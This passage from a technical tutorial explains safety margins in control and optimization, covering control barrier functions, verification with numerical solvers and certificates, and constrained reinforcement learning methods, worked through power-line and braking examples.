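| Fades with distance, first setting | −7.0 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |
| Fades with distance, second setting | −4.4 m | 0.35 m | 4.7 m |

As with the power line, the compensation moved the resting point. The strongest setting doubled the following distance, which few truck operators would accept. Compensation that fades with distance gave a much better guarantee than the weaker constant version and added about the same following distance.

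Even the best guarantee in the table does not rule out a collision, because it only keeps h above −4.4 metres and the required gap at a standstill is 2 metres. The tests provide better evidence for these settings, since h stayed positive, but they consisted of only three runs of a single braking profile.

### Acting at sampled times

The proof assumes that the controller adjusts its action continuously. Real controllers usually measure the state at intervals of length T and hold each action until the next measurement. On the line, a load that starts at zero with γ = 1 may rise at a rate of 1. If the controller holds that rate for 1.5 units of time, the load reaches 1.5, even though the action met the condition when the controller chose it.

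Over one interval, h falls to (1 − γT)h, so the line stays safe as long as γT is at most 1. In practice, this limits the decay rate γ to at most 1/T. Most systems also need compensation because the effect of a constant action on h changes as the system moves.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compare ways of adding this compensation using two measures. The controller margin is the amount added to the condition, like σ above. The physical margin is the greatest distance from the edge of the safe set at which the new condition stops h from falling. It therefore measures how much of that set the controller may lose because it acts only at intervals.

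An existing method bounds how far the system can travel in one interval and how much the condition can change over that distance. Its physical margin grows roughly in proportion to T when the intervals are short. One of the new methods instead uses η, a bound on how quickly the decline of h can accelerate during the interval. It requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh + ηT/2, with γT at most 1

The physical margin is then ηT/(2γ). At the highest allowed decay rate, γ = 1/T, it equals ηT²/2, so halving the interval T cuts the margin to a quarter. If η is 0.2, the margin is 0.025 for an interval of 0.5 and about 0.006 for an interval of 0.25.

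Breeden and colleagues tested the methods in simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation. The new methods completed the tasks in cases where the older method failed. A margin that is larger than necessary can therefore prevent a system from completing a task it could complete safely.

### Limited braking

Many natural choices of h aren't control barrier functions. Suppose a car approaches a wall at speed v, and h is its distance D from the wall. Then dh/dt = −v, which doesn't depend on braking, because braking has to change the speed before it can affect the distance. If v is above γD, no action can meet the condition at that moment.

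A better h subtracts the distance the car needs to stop. If the brakes can slow it by at most a, that distance is v²/(2a), so

h = D − v²/(2a)

Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink at a rate of v, so dh/dt is zero and the condition holds for any γ. This h is therefore a valid control barrier function. At 20 m/s with a = 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 40 metres. A car 30 metres from the wall has a positive D, but its h is −10 metres and a crash is unavoidable.

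The filter limits the car's acceleration u to at most a(γh/v − 1). For a car 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, h is 10 metres. With γ = 0.1 the car has to brake at 4.75 m/s², with γ = 1 at 2.5 m/s², and with γ = 2 it doesn't have to brake yet. The car stays safe in the model at all three values. If the driver keeps pressing the accelerator, the car eventually stops at the wall, so the margin is again zero.

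This h depends on the assumed braking deceleration, a. On a wet road where a is only 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 80 metres. The car 50 metres away, with a calculated h of 10 metres, would then hit the wall at about 12 m/s even if it braked fully at once.

Another approach applies the condition in stages. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) describes such higher-order barriers for cases where the action affects h only indirectly. For the car, the first stage requires v ≤ γ₁D, and the second limits how fast the car may approach that speed limit. This is simple to set up, but it may require more braking than the car has. At the speed limit, the car has to brake at γ₁v, so a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at no more than 5 m/s² needs a γ₁ of at most 0.25. It can then travel at 20 m/s only if it is at least 80 metres from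 the wall, which is twice its stopping distance.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues give a less obvious example. For an upright pendulum, they limit the angle and speed to a safe set shaped like an ellipse, with its axes along those two quantities. The corresponding h fails their test for a control barrier function because, at the largest allowed angle and zero speed, the motor has no immediate effect on h and nothing else raises it. Adding a term that multiplies angle by speed tilts the ellipse. The new set penalizes outward motion more than inward motion, and its h passes the test.

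### Choosing the decay rate

A low γ makes the system slow down early, which reduces performance. A high γ lets it keep its speed for longer, but the controller must then react quickly near the limit. A high γ also reduces the violation caused by an uncompensated disturbance, since w/γ is smaller. Sampling and limited actuators restrict how high γ can go, so no single value is best for every purpose.

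Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, make the decay rate adjustable. The condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −ωγh, and the filter optimizes ω together with the action, with a penalty for raising ω above its preferred value. The system still can't leave the safe set, because the right-hand side is zero at the set's boundary for every ω.

On the line, suppose the preferred ω is 1, γ is 1, and the filter weighs squared changes to ω and to the action equally. If the controller always proposes increasing the load at a rate of 1, the load reaches 0.95 after about 2.7 units of time, compared with 3.0 under a fixed decay rate. If it always proposes a rate of 10, the load reaches 0.95 after about 1.1. A more aggressive controller therefore reaches the true limit sooner, which wasn't the case under a fixed decay rate. The load approaches 1 in both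 cases.

The main advantage is that designers have less to check. Without limits on the action, they only need to check that h is rising on its own at points on the edge of the safe set where the action has no immediate effect on h. For an ordinary control barrier function, they would also have to find a limit on how fast h may fall that works at every point inside the safe set where the action has no such effect. Ong and colleagues prove that their filter always has a solution in the safe set under these conditions, and demonstrate it on a simulated satellite.

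This flexibility can't make an invalid h valid. If a designer uses the car's distance to the wall, D, as h, the filter can satisfy the condition at any point before the crash by raising ω to v/(γD). But as the car nears the wall at a constant speed v, the required ω grows without bound, and at the wall no value works.

### Unwanted resting points

A safety filter can also bring a system to rest in the wrong place. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal behind a long, flat wall. The filter removes the part of its motion that would take it into the wall. When the robot is directly opposite the goal, no other motion remains, so it stops. If something nudges it sideways, the controller steers it back to the same spot.

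Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show that a quadratic program combining a goal with a control barrier function can create stable resting points on the boundary of the unsafe set. This can happen even when the system is linear and there is only one convex unsafe region. A robot that stops at such a point fails its task and has a safety margin of zero, where an error in the position of the boundary would do the most harm.

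*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) works out where all such resting points can occur. The paper's modified program removes the unwanted ones inside the safe set and those on its edge where the action has no immediate effect on h. It also makes the goal locally stable, so a system that starts close enough will reach it. Other unwanted resting points on the edge may remain. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* also studies filtered systems that move away without bound or circle forever.

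Part of the problem is that the filter finds the smallest correction at the current moment without accounting for the route ahead. Garg and colleagues call such actions myopic and describe a barrier that checks predicted motion for future violations and adjusts the action early. A predictive controller with margins that grow along its plan can also look ahead, but it must solve a larger optimization problem at each step.

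### Barriers built from a backup controller

Finding a valid h is hard when a system has both limited actuators and disturbances. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) builds one from a backup controller that can bring the system to rest at a chosen reference point. A dynamic safety margin measures how much clearance the system would keep from its limits if the backup controller took over now and the reference stayed fixed. The robust version accounts for every disturbance within a known bound.

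For the car, the reference could be a stopping point in front of the wall. The filter can change both the acceleration and the stopping point. Leaving the stopping point where it is and following the backup controller is always acceptable, so the filter's optimization problem always has a solution. The designer still needs a suitable backup controller and a correct bound on the disturbance.

Despite its name, a dynamic safety margin serves as h, and the filter may let it fall to zero. The system keeps some real distance from the limit if the disturbance is milder than the worst case, as the power line did when it had compensation and demand was steady, but that distance can disappear in the worst case.

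Freire and colleagues contrast their approach with input-to-state safety, which is generally less conservative but tends to allow small violations. Whether these are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. A power line may survive a brief overload because its conductor takes time to heat up, but a truck that closes the last few metres too quickly will crash.

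## What a margin does to a proof

The proofs so far have been short enough to do by hand. For a larger system, engineers need software to check the safety claim, and that software usually works with rounded numbers. Whether the software finds a proof can then depend on whether the claim has a little slack.

### What a verifier has to check

For a pass-fail constraint, the verifier has to show that h(x) ≥ 0. Checking this for one load on the power line takes a single subtraction, but verifying a controller requires showing it for every load the controller could choose. A tightened constraint changes the claim to h(x) ≥ δ, which takes the same work to prove.

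A control barrier function requires more proof, because the verifier must show that every safe state has an action that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −γh. Xu and colleagues point out that such an action always exists if actions are unlimited and always affect h. Most of the work in the proof therefore comes from the limits of real equipment.

Suppose demand pushes the load up at a rate of 0.05, and the controller can cut it at a rate of at most c. Under the strongest cut, dh/dt is c − 0.05, so the condition is

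c − 0.05 + γh ≥ 0

At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so c must be at least 0.05. If c is 0.03 and γ is 1, the condition fails at every load above 0.98. If c is 0.08, the condition holds throughout the safe set, with 0.03 to spare at the edge.

The verifier did not have to search through the actions here, because the strongest cut was always the best one. The same trick works whenever dh/dt has the form r(x) + b(x)u and u can take any value from −a to a. The claim "for every state there is an action" then becomes an ordinary inequality:

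r(x) + a|b(x)| + γh(x) ≥ 0 for every safe state x

The verifier also has to check that the controller picks such actions. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers controllers whose output changes smoothly enough with the state, so a controller that jumps between actions needs a separate argument.

| Method | What the verifier checks | What the claim also relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail constraint | h ≥ 0 for every possible decision | The verified limit being correct |
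| Tightened constraint | h ≥ δ for every possible decision | h overstating the true distance by at most δ |
| Control barrier function | Every safe state has an action with dh/dt ≥ −γh | A safe starting state and a controller that picks such an action |
| Logarithmic barrier | h > 0 at every step of the search, or a bound on the total cost | For the cost bound, a lower bound on f |

With a logarithmic barrier, the first option is simple if someone recorded the search, because the solver already evaluates h at each step and can reject any step that leaves the safe set. For a learning policy, the claim must cover every training update and usually holds only with high probability. The second option uses only the final cost.

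### A bound from the total cost

Suppose the total cost f − μ log h is at most J, and f is never below f_min. Then

−μ log h ≤ J − f ≤ J − f_min

h ≥ exp(−(J − f_min)/μ)

For the power line with μ = 0.1 and a price of 1, the load settles at 0.9, and the cost J is −0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1, or about −0.670. Since f is at least −1 everywhere in the safe set, J − f_min is at most about 0.330. This guarantees that h is at least exp(−3.30), or about 0.037, compared with the actual margin of 0.1.

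The gap matters on the hot day, when the line needs a margin of 0.05. The line is safe, but this bound can't prove it, even if the auditor knows exactly how far the true limit has fallen.

The bound is loose because it allows for a decision that reaches the lowest possible f while incurring the largest possible penalty. If x is the actual decision, the proven margin equals the actual margin times exp(−(f(x) − f_min)/μ). With the objective px, the barrier's loss, f(x) − f_min, is μ at every price p, so the proven margin is always 1/e, or about 37%, of the actual margin. In other cases the proportion is much smaller.

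| Case, with μ = 0.1 | Actual margin | Proven margin |
|---|---|---|
| Load of 0.9, price 1 | 0.1 | 0.037 |
| Load of 0.99, price 10 | 0.01 | 0.0037 |
| Load of 0.9, price 1, f_min set to −1.25 | 0.1 | 0.0030 |
| Load of 0.5, price 1 | 0.5 | 0.0034 |

In the third case, the auditor uses the line's physical capacity of 1.25 to bound f, which is valid but careless. In the last case, the optimizer stopped early. The margin is five times as large as at the optimum, but the bound is weaker because the total cost is higher.

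An auditor who can see the load can compute h directly. The cost bound is useful when the auditor knows the cost but not every state. For example, if a search starts at a load of 0.5 and never raises the total cost, h stays above 0.0034 at every later step. Feller and Ebenbauer's argument for relaxed barriers had the same structure, with a cost that never rises from one plan to the next.

A small barrier weight makes the bound nearly worthless. If μ were 0.01 in that search, the guaranteed margin would be about 10⁻²². The bound would still prove that h is positive, but the margin would be too small for any sensor or computer on a power line to distinguish from zero.

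With several constraints, the bound holds for each one if no constraint function exceeds 1, because the other logarithmic terms then cannot lower the cost.

### When only the average cost is known

Loads vary, and an operator may know only the average total cost. Markov's inequality still gives a bound. If a quantity is never negative, the chance that it reaches k times its average is at most 1/k.

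If h never exceeds 1, then −log h is never negative, and its average is at most (J − f_min)/μ, where J now bounds the average total cost. For any level a between 0 and 1,

P(h ≤ a) ≤ (J − f_min) / (μ log(1/a))

Suppose the average cost on the line is −0.6 with μ = 0.1. Then −log h averages at most 4, and the chance that the margin h is 0.001 or less is at most 4/6.9, or 58%. This bound falls to 1% only for a margin of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴.

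The logarithmic penalty gives a weak guarantee because it grows so slowly near the limit that a few very close approaches barely raise the average. A penalty of μ/h would give a much stronger one. If 1/h averages 20, the chance of a margin of 0.001 or less is at most 2%. Designers who want a probabilistic guarantee from a penalty therefore have a reason to choose one that grows faster than the logarithm.

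A finite average cost proves that the probability of leaving the safe set is zero, because any positive chance of leaving would make the average infinite. But operators can't establish a finite average by simulation. If 1,000 independent runs all stay inside, the chance of a violation could still be as high as about 0.3% per run, at 95% confidence.

### Solvers that need slack

Verification software often searches for a counterexample, a state that meets the assumptions but breaks the claim. If the software can show that no counterexample exists, the claim is true. For formulas that include the sine function, however, no algorithm can decide exactly in every case whether a counterexample exists.

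Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoid the problem by allowing an error in one direction. The user supplies a formula that describes the counterexample and a small precision δ. A δ-complete procedure then gives one of two answers:

- "Unsat" means that no counterexample exists.
- "δ-sat" means that a counterexample exists if every numerical condition is loosened by δ.

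Sometimes both are true, and the procedure may then give either.

To prove that h ≥ 0, the verifier searches for a decision with h < 0. Loosening this condition by δ gives h < δ. If every possible decision satisfies the tightened constraint h ≥ δ, the loosened formula has no solution either, so the procedure must return "unsat" and the proof succeeds.

There is no such assurance when an optimizer settles at h = 0. A decision with h < δ then exists for every positive δ, so "δ-sat" is a correct answer at every precision, and the procedure may never confirm that h ≥ 0 even though it is true. A margin of 0.001 lets the procedure confirm the claim at a precision of 0.001.

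This slack is added to the slack for errors in the limit. To prove that the line is safe on the hot day, the verifier has to show that h ≥ 0.05. At a precision of 0.01, it is guaranteed to succeed only if h is at least 0.06, so the load has to stay at or below 0.94.

The method assumes that every variable has a bounded range and that the software can compute every function to any desired accuracy. The second assumption is mild, since polynomials, exponentials, sines and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations all satisfy it.

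Gao and colleagues' proof also shows why more slack makes the formula easier to check. The method is to evaluate the formula at every point on a grid covering the variables' ranges, with points close enough that no function changes by more than δ/4 between neighbours. Suppose the functions change by at most 1 per unit and each of six variables ranges from 0 to 1. The grid then needs about 4 billion points (40 per variable) when δ is 0.1, and about 4 quadrillion (400 per variable) when δ is 0.01.

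Practical solvers save work by discarding whole boxes of values at once. If x = y², with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4, the solver can drop every y above 2 without testing individual points. The problem is still hard in the worst case. It is NP-complete with exponentials and trigonometric functions, and with differential equations it can be PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder.

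A control barrier function needs a different kind of formula, because its condition says that for every state there is an action. Gao and colleagues handle such statements in a companion paper, *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012). The procedure answers either that the statement is true or that a version strengthened by δ is false. When the states range over fixed intervals, the strengthened version is

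dh/dt ≥ −γh + δ

This is the previous section's condition with compensation, where σ = δ. If a suitable action exists everywhere even with the compensation, the procedure must answer "true". The controller that could cut the load at a rate of 0.08 had 0.03 to spare, so any precision up to 0.03 works. A controller limited to 0.05 also keeps the line safe, but its condition holds with equality at the edge, so the procedure may fail to confirm that it is safe.

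The paper also shows that both the bounded ranges and the relaxation are necessary, because the general problem stays undecidable without either one.

Gao and colleagues argue that a "δ-sat" answer is useful too, since a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe can hardly count as safe in practice. This is convincing for a power line, where δ can be far smaller than any measurement error, but less so if the user picks a large δ to save time. At a precision of 0.1, for example, the procedure could flag a load of 0.92.

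### Which safe systems have certificates

A designer who can't find a certificate can use a converse theorem to learn whether one exists. These theorems are called converse because they start from the premise that a system is safe and conclude that a certificate exists, the reverse of the usual argument.

Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, start with a system of four states. It begins in state 1 and can move from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. State 4 is unsafe. A certificate assigns a number to each state so that no move raises the number and state 4 has a higher number than state 1. This system has no certificate, because the numbers can't rise along the path from 1 to 4. If the last move goes from 4 to 2 instead, assigning 1 to state 4 and 0 to every other state gives a certificate. In finite systems like this one, a certificate exists exactly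 when no path leads from the starting state to an unsafe one.

Continuous systems need an extra condition. Prajna and Rantzer prove that a safe system with a fixed controller has a certificate if the relevant sets are closed and bounded and some function falls at a strictly positive rate along every trajectory in the region. No function can fall at a resting point, where the state doesn't change, so this condition excludes a power line that settles at a steady load. Prajna and Rantzer suggest cutting out a small area around the resting point. This works if the area contains no starting or unsafe states and trajectories either can't enter it or can't leave it.

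Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, uses a different condition, robustness. A system is robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, it stays safe when a disturbance changes its rate of motion by up to ε. He proves that every robustly safe system has a barrier certificate if the dynamics are smooth, the starting and unsafe sets do not touch, and the set of safe states is bounded.

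His certificates are strict, meaning the system must be moving inward wherever the certificate is zero. The power line shows why a strict certificate needs slack. With γ = 1 and a controller that always pushes for more load, the filter gives dx/dt = 1 − x, as in the previous section. A line that starts at any load up to 0.9 then never exceeds 1, but a steady disturbance of ε takes it to 1 + ε, so it isn't robustly safe. It also has no strict certificate, because the certificate would have to be zero somewhere between 0.9 and 1, and the load moves outward everywhere in that range except at 1, where it stands still.

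With a compensation of σ = 0.1, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.9 − x. Now 0.95 − x is a strict certificate, because the load falls at a rate of 0.05 when it equals 0.95.

The uncompensated line can be proved safe, since dh/dt ≥ −γh holds and implies safety. But the two sides are equal at every load, so a rounding error in the wrong direction makes the check fail.

Ratschan builds his certificate from the set of all states that the disturbed system could reach. Inside this set, the certificate's value is the time since the undisturbed system crossed the set's edge, so it rises at a rate of 1. Robustness ensures that the system crosses only once. If it could return to the edge, a small disturbance there would push it out of the set, but the set already contains every state that the disturbed system could reach.

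Later work relaxes the assumptions. *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Ghanbarpour, 2022) allows unbounded safe sets, systems with several possible futures from the same state, and a disturbance whose permitted size varies from place to place. It also applies the result to sampled control. If a continuously updated controller is robustly safe, then under some further conditions, including a bounded safe set, it can stay safe while holding each action between updates, and the time between updates never has to shrink toward zero. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, 2022) proves that robustly safe systems have a barrier function that is also a Lyapunov function, the standard tool for proving that a system returns to a set after leaving it.

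These theorems guarantee that a certificate exists, but not that it will be a short polynomial or a small neural network. Ratschan's construction needs the reachable set, and certificates were meant to avoid computing that set. He does show that the states reachable over a finite time are enough to build a robust safe set. However, if the system tolerates disturbances up to ε, the resulting set is guaranteed to tolerate only ε/2.

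### From a numerical answer to an exact proof

If the dynamics and the safe set are described by polynomials, a designer can prove an inequality of the form "this polynomial is never negative" by writing the polynomial as a sum of squares. Computers find such sums by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices. Because the solutions are in floating-point numbers, the squares add up only approximately to the original polynomial, and an approximate match doesn't prove the inequality.

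Peyrl and Parrilo (2008), in *Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients*, show how to repair this by rounding. One of their examples is the polynomial

2a⁴ + 2a³b − a²b² + 5b⁴

It equals zᵀQz, where z lists the terms a², ab and b², and Q is the matrix

[2, 1, −y; 1, 2y − 1, 0; −y, 0, 5]

Semicolons separate the rows, and y can be any number because its contributions cancel. If Q is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, the polynomial is a sum of squares. Q is positive semidefinite when y is between (√65 − 5)/4, about 0.766, and 3.

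If the solver returns y = 1.9999998, rounding to 2 gives an exact decomposition:

5(b² − 2a²/5)² + 3(ab + a²/3)² + 13a⁴/15

Anyone can check this by multiplying it out by hand. Rounding works because 2 is well inside the permitted range. At y = 2 the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.65, and a change to the matrix smaller than this can't make any eigenvalue negative.

Suppose instead that the designer asked for the smallest possible y. The answer is irrational, so every decimal the solver returns is slightly off, and if it is too low the proof fails. Writing the exact optimum symbolically is impractical for larger problems. Peyrl and Parrilo cite a calculation for a typical problem with a 20 × 20 matrix and 105 constraints, where the exact optimum is the root of a polynomial of degree about 1.67 × 10⁴¹.

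Their method therefore assumes strict feasibility, meaning that some solution has only positive eigenvalues. They also explain that one can find a solution far from the edge by minimizing −log det Q, a logarithmic barrier for matrices, with no other objective. In this example the minimum is at exactly y = 2. Letting the solver optimize all the way to the edge leaves no room for rounding, so an engineer looking for a proof has the same reason to keep a barrier active as an operator who wants a margin on the line.

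Strict feasibility fails when the polynomial is zero at a point where z is not, because zᵀQz is then zero there and Q has a zero eigenvalue in every decomposition. This happens when a barrier condition holds with equality at some state, as it does for a system at rest on the edge of its safe set. *Facial reduction for exact polynomial sum of squares decomposition* (2020) describes a method that finds the zeros algebraically and removes the directions they force to zero. After that, either algebra alone completes the exact decomposition or the smaller problem has enough slack for rounding.

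Even with slack, this method can fail to prove a true claim, because some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares.

### Scoring a whole trajectory

Many safety requirements concern timing as well as levels. A rule might allow a line to run above 95% of its rating as long as the load soon comes down. Temporal logic expresses such rules with operators like "always" and "eventually". In its original form, a formula is only true or false. Fainekos and Pappas, and later Donzé and Maler, also gave formulas a number. Its sign shows whether the formula is true, and its size shows how much disturbance is possible before that changes.

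The rules for calculating it are short:

- A basic condition such as h ≥ 0 has the value of h at that moment.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "Always" takes the lowest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Suppose the line's load x at six successive times is 0.60, 0.75, 0.90, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.85. The first rule is that the load must never exceed 1. The smallest value of 1 − x is 0.03, at the fourth time, so the rule holds with a score of 0.03.

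The second rule requires the load x to fall to 0.90 or less within two steps whenever it exceeds 0.95. At each time, the rule is met if the load is at most 0.95 or reaches 0.90 or less within two steps, so the score is the larger of 0.95 − x now and the highest value of 0.90 − x over the current step and the next two.

| Time | Load | 0.95 − x | Best of 0.90 − x within two steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
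| 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.97 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The second rule holds with a score of 0.05, the lowest in the last column. Both rules together score 0.03. If every load reading is off by less than 0.03 in either direction, the verdict stays the same. Each operation in the list changes its output by no more than the largest change in its inputs, so the formula can't amplify an error.

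The hot day lowers the limit in the first rule by 0.05, so the score falls from 0.03 to −0.02 and the trajectory now breaks the rule.

The score covers only the recorded times. The load changed by up to 0.15 per step, so between two readings it could have risen above both by half of that, or 0.075. To be sure the load never exceeded 1, the operator would have to take a reading at least every 0.4 steps, which would limit the hidden rise to 0.03.

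One simulation can also prove that the rules hold for a range of starting loads. If the controller never lets two trajectories drift further apart than they started, every trajectory that begins within 0.03 of the scored one also satisfies both rules, apart from borderline cases.

The score for an "always" requirement depends only on the worst moment, so a load of 0.97 against a limit of 1 scores 0.03 whether it lasts a second or an hour. Those are very different risks for a conductor that takes time to heat up. If a formula combines load and temperature, the margins also have different units, so whether 0.03 or 2 degrees counts as smaller depends on how the engineer scales them.

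### Certificates written as neural networks

Polynomials and hand-derived formulas become impractical for systems with many interacting parts. Ammann writes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be unattainable. The programme instead proposes training a second network as the certificate. The certificates it lists include barrier functions, which are classical, and control barrier functions, which are neural. The approach depends on certificates being far easier to check than to find.

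A small example shows what the checker does. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose training on the power line produces

h(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − 0.5 · ReLU(x − 0.8)

For loads x from 0 to 0.8, h is 1 − x, and above 0.8 it is 1.4 − 1.5x. The checker handles each straight piece separately. The second piece reaches zero at a load of 0.933, so the learned safe set lies inside the verified limit. On both pieces h falls as the load rises, so holding the load steady always satisfies the barrier condition, and the certificate is valid.

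The learned edge leaves a gap of 0.067 to the verified limit, which would be enough on the hot day. But the check doesn't require this gap. If training rewards a larger safe set, the edge will move toward 1, and the certificate will stay valid throughout.

For larger networks, the number of pieces determines the work. With n state variables and one layer of k ReLUs, the network has at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, n)

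linear pieces, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from k.

| State variables | ReLUs | Most pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 211 |
| 2 | 100 | 5,051 |
| 6 | 20 | 60,460 |
| 6 | 100 | about 1.27 billion |

Extra layers can add many more pieces. If the checker only has to show that the system never moves outward at the edge, it can skip most pieces and check only those where h reaches zero. Where two pieces meet, h has no single slope, so one safe approach is to require a single action that works for both slopes.

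The checker can also avoid counting pieces by bounding the network's output over small boxes. This method again requires slack, because a bound over a box is always somewhat pessimistic. If the network was trained to satisfy its condition with slack, the checker can use larger boxes and finish sooner.

A failed check often produces a counterexample, a specific state where the condition does not hold. Ammann wants the programme's software to store certificates with the models they concern, retrieve these counterexamples and use them in the next round of search. For control systems, this is still a plan, and the programme is initially focusing its applications on cybersecurity.

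### What slack can't prove

Each of these methods assumes the model is correct. The operator has the same constraint function, controller and certificate on the mild day and the hot day, so any calculation that uses only the model gives the same result on both days, however much slack it finds.

The bound δ on the error in h must therefore come from outside the model. An engineer can reduce that error by adding temperature to the model, so the limit falls as the air warms. The proof then covers hot days, but it depends on the accuracy of the thermometer and of the formula that links heat to sag. Each addition replaces one unproven assumption with others, which may be easier to test.

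Testing them is partly a job for people outside the project. Ammann notes that someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them. A regulator who receives a certificate for the power line can rerun the checker in minutes or hours, but has to inspect the sensors, the wiring and the software that connects them to find out whether the certificate's x is the load on the actual conductor.

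## Experiments with learned policies and language models

The proofs in the previous section start from a formula for h, which a reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't have. The agent instead observes a cost after each action, and its designer limits the total cost, so a margin protects that limit rather than the boundary defined by h.

### Limits on an average

Researchers call this setup a constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state, picks an action and receives a reward and a cost. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most some limit d. The constraint function is then

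h = d − expected total cost

This h describes a whole policy rather than the individual states it visits. A barrier on h therefore keeps the average cost below the limit, but individual episodes can still exceed it.

Suppose each day with an overload on the power line has a cost of 1, and the limit on the average daily cost is 0.2. A policy that overloads the line every tenth day has an average cost of 0.1, which is 0.1 below the limit, so its h is 0.1. With a barrier weight of 0.1, the barrier adds a penalty of only 0.23. A barrier on each day's load would rule out the policy, because the penalty would be infinite on the overloaded days.

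A limit on the average number of violations per episode can still bound the share of episodes that have any. If the average is at most 0.1, Markov's inequality implies that at least 90% of episodes have no violation. If the limit is 5, the inequality gives no useful bound on that share.

Discounting weakens the limit further. Many algorithms give later violations less weight, for example 1% less per step. A violation at step 230 then counts as 0.99²³⁰, or about 0.099. An agent that caused one violation at that step in every episode would meet a discounted limit of 0.1.

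Instead of limiting the average cost over all outcomes, designers can limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the policy that overloads the line every tenth day, CVaR is 1 over the worst tenth of days and 0.2 over the worst half. With a limit of 0.2, the policy fails if designers choose the worst tenth and passes if they choose the worst half.

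*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses CVaR to adjust the penalty coefficient during training, and proves that this gives a stronger signal of violations than expected cost does. In a driving simulator with random traffic, its agent had lower costs and higher returns than the baselines. CVaR averages over whole episodes, so it doesn't measure how close the agent came to an accident in episodes that ended without one.

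### An early barrier on expected cost

*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) adds a logarithmic barrier to proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a neural network in small steps. The resulting method, Interior-point Policy Optimization, maximizes the usual reward objective plus (1/t) log h for each constraint, so the barrier weight μ is 1/t.

Experiments compared a barrier method with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which solves a small constrained problem at each update, and primal-dual optimization, a Lagrangian method that adjusts a penalty coefficient during training. On three simulated control tasks, with ten runs each, the barrier method earned more reward than CPO and kept the constrained quantity lower, although CPO converged faster. The Lagrangian method sometimes did as well as the barrier method, but its results depended on the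 initial coefficient and the learning rate.

One of these tasks provides a rare measurement of where a policy settles. An agent moves around a square that contains two apples and eight bombs, and earns reward for collecting apples. The limit was an average of one bomb per episode. CPO settled at about 1, a margin of about 0, and the barrier method settled at about 0.25, a margin of about 0.75. CPO ended up collecting more bombs than an untrained policy, which collected about 0.8.

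The larger margin reduced reward by almost nothing. Both methods earned nearly the same reward as the corresponding unconstrained algorithms, so the limit was too loose to restrict them much. This fits the theory, because a barrier leaves a wide margin when the multiplier is small. It doesn't show that a wide margin would have so little effect on reward when the limit binds.

The methods also differed in more than the barrier. CPO builds on an older algorithm, trust region policy optimization, which updates the policy differently. A cleaner test would vary only the barrier weight. Liu and colleagues varied that weight in another experiment and found that a larger t, which weakens the barrier, raised both reward and cost and slowed convergence.

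They prove that the loss from the barrier is at most m/t for m constraints, the same as the mμ bound for convex problems. Their proof assumes that any policy where the slope of the total objective is zero is the best policy. This is true in convex problems, but problems with neural networks generally aren't convex. The bound failed in the earlier example with cos x for the same reason. The bound also applies to the simplified objective used for each update, not to the reward the agent later earns.

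Another weakness is that training can start above the limit. In the main version of the bomb task, the limit is 0.1, but an untrained policy collects about 0.8. The logarithm is undefined at that value, and the published algorithm has no separate phase for finding an allowed policy.

Liu and colleagues consider t easy to tune because reward and cost both rise with it, so a binary search can find a good value. They usually start with t equal to the highest total reward. On the power line, a price of 1 would give a t of 1, a barrier weight of 1 and a load of zero. A price of 10 would give a barrier weight of 0.1 and a load of 0.99. A higher price moves the load toward the limit both directly and by weakening the barrier under this rule. The search would have to correct this, and each trial value requires more training.

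### Staying safe while learning

A solver can discard an unsafe trial point, but testing unsafe settings on a real factory machine may break it. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) presents LB-SGD, a method for problems where every trial has to be safe. It works without formulas for the objective or the constraints. Instead, it uses noisy measurements to estimate the slope of the objective plus the barrier, then moves downhill.

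The guarantee comes from the length of each step. LB-SGD moves only as far as it can without letting any h fall below half its current value. For one constraint, the step can be at most

h / (2s + √(hM))

where s is the slope of h along the step and M limits how quickly that slope can change. On the power line, h is a straight line and M can be zero, so the controller may cover at most half the remaining distance. From a load of 0.8 it may go to 0.9. If the operator knows only that M is at most 1, the step shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.08.

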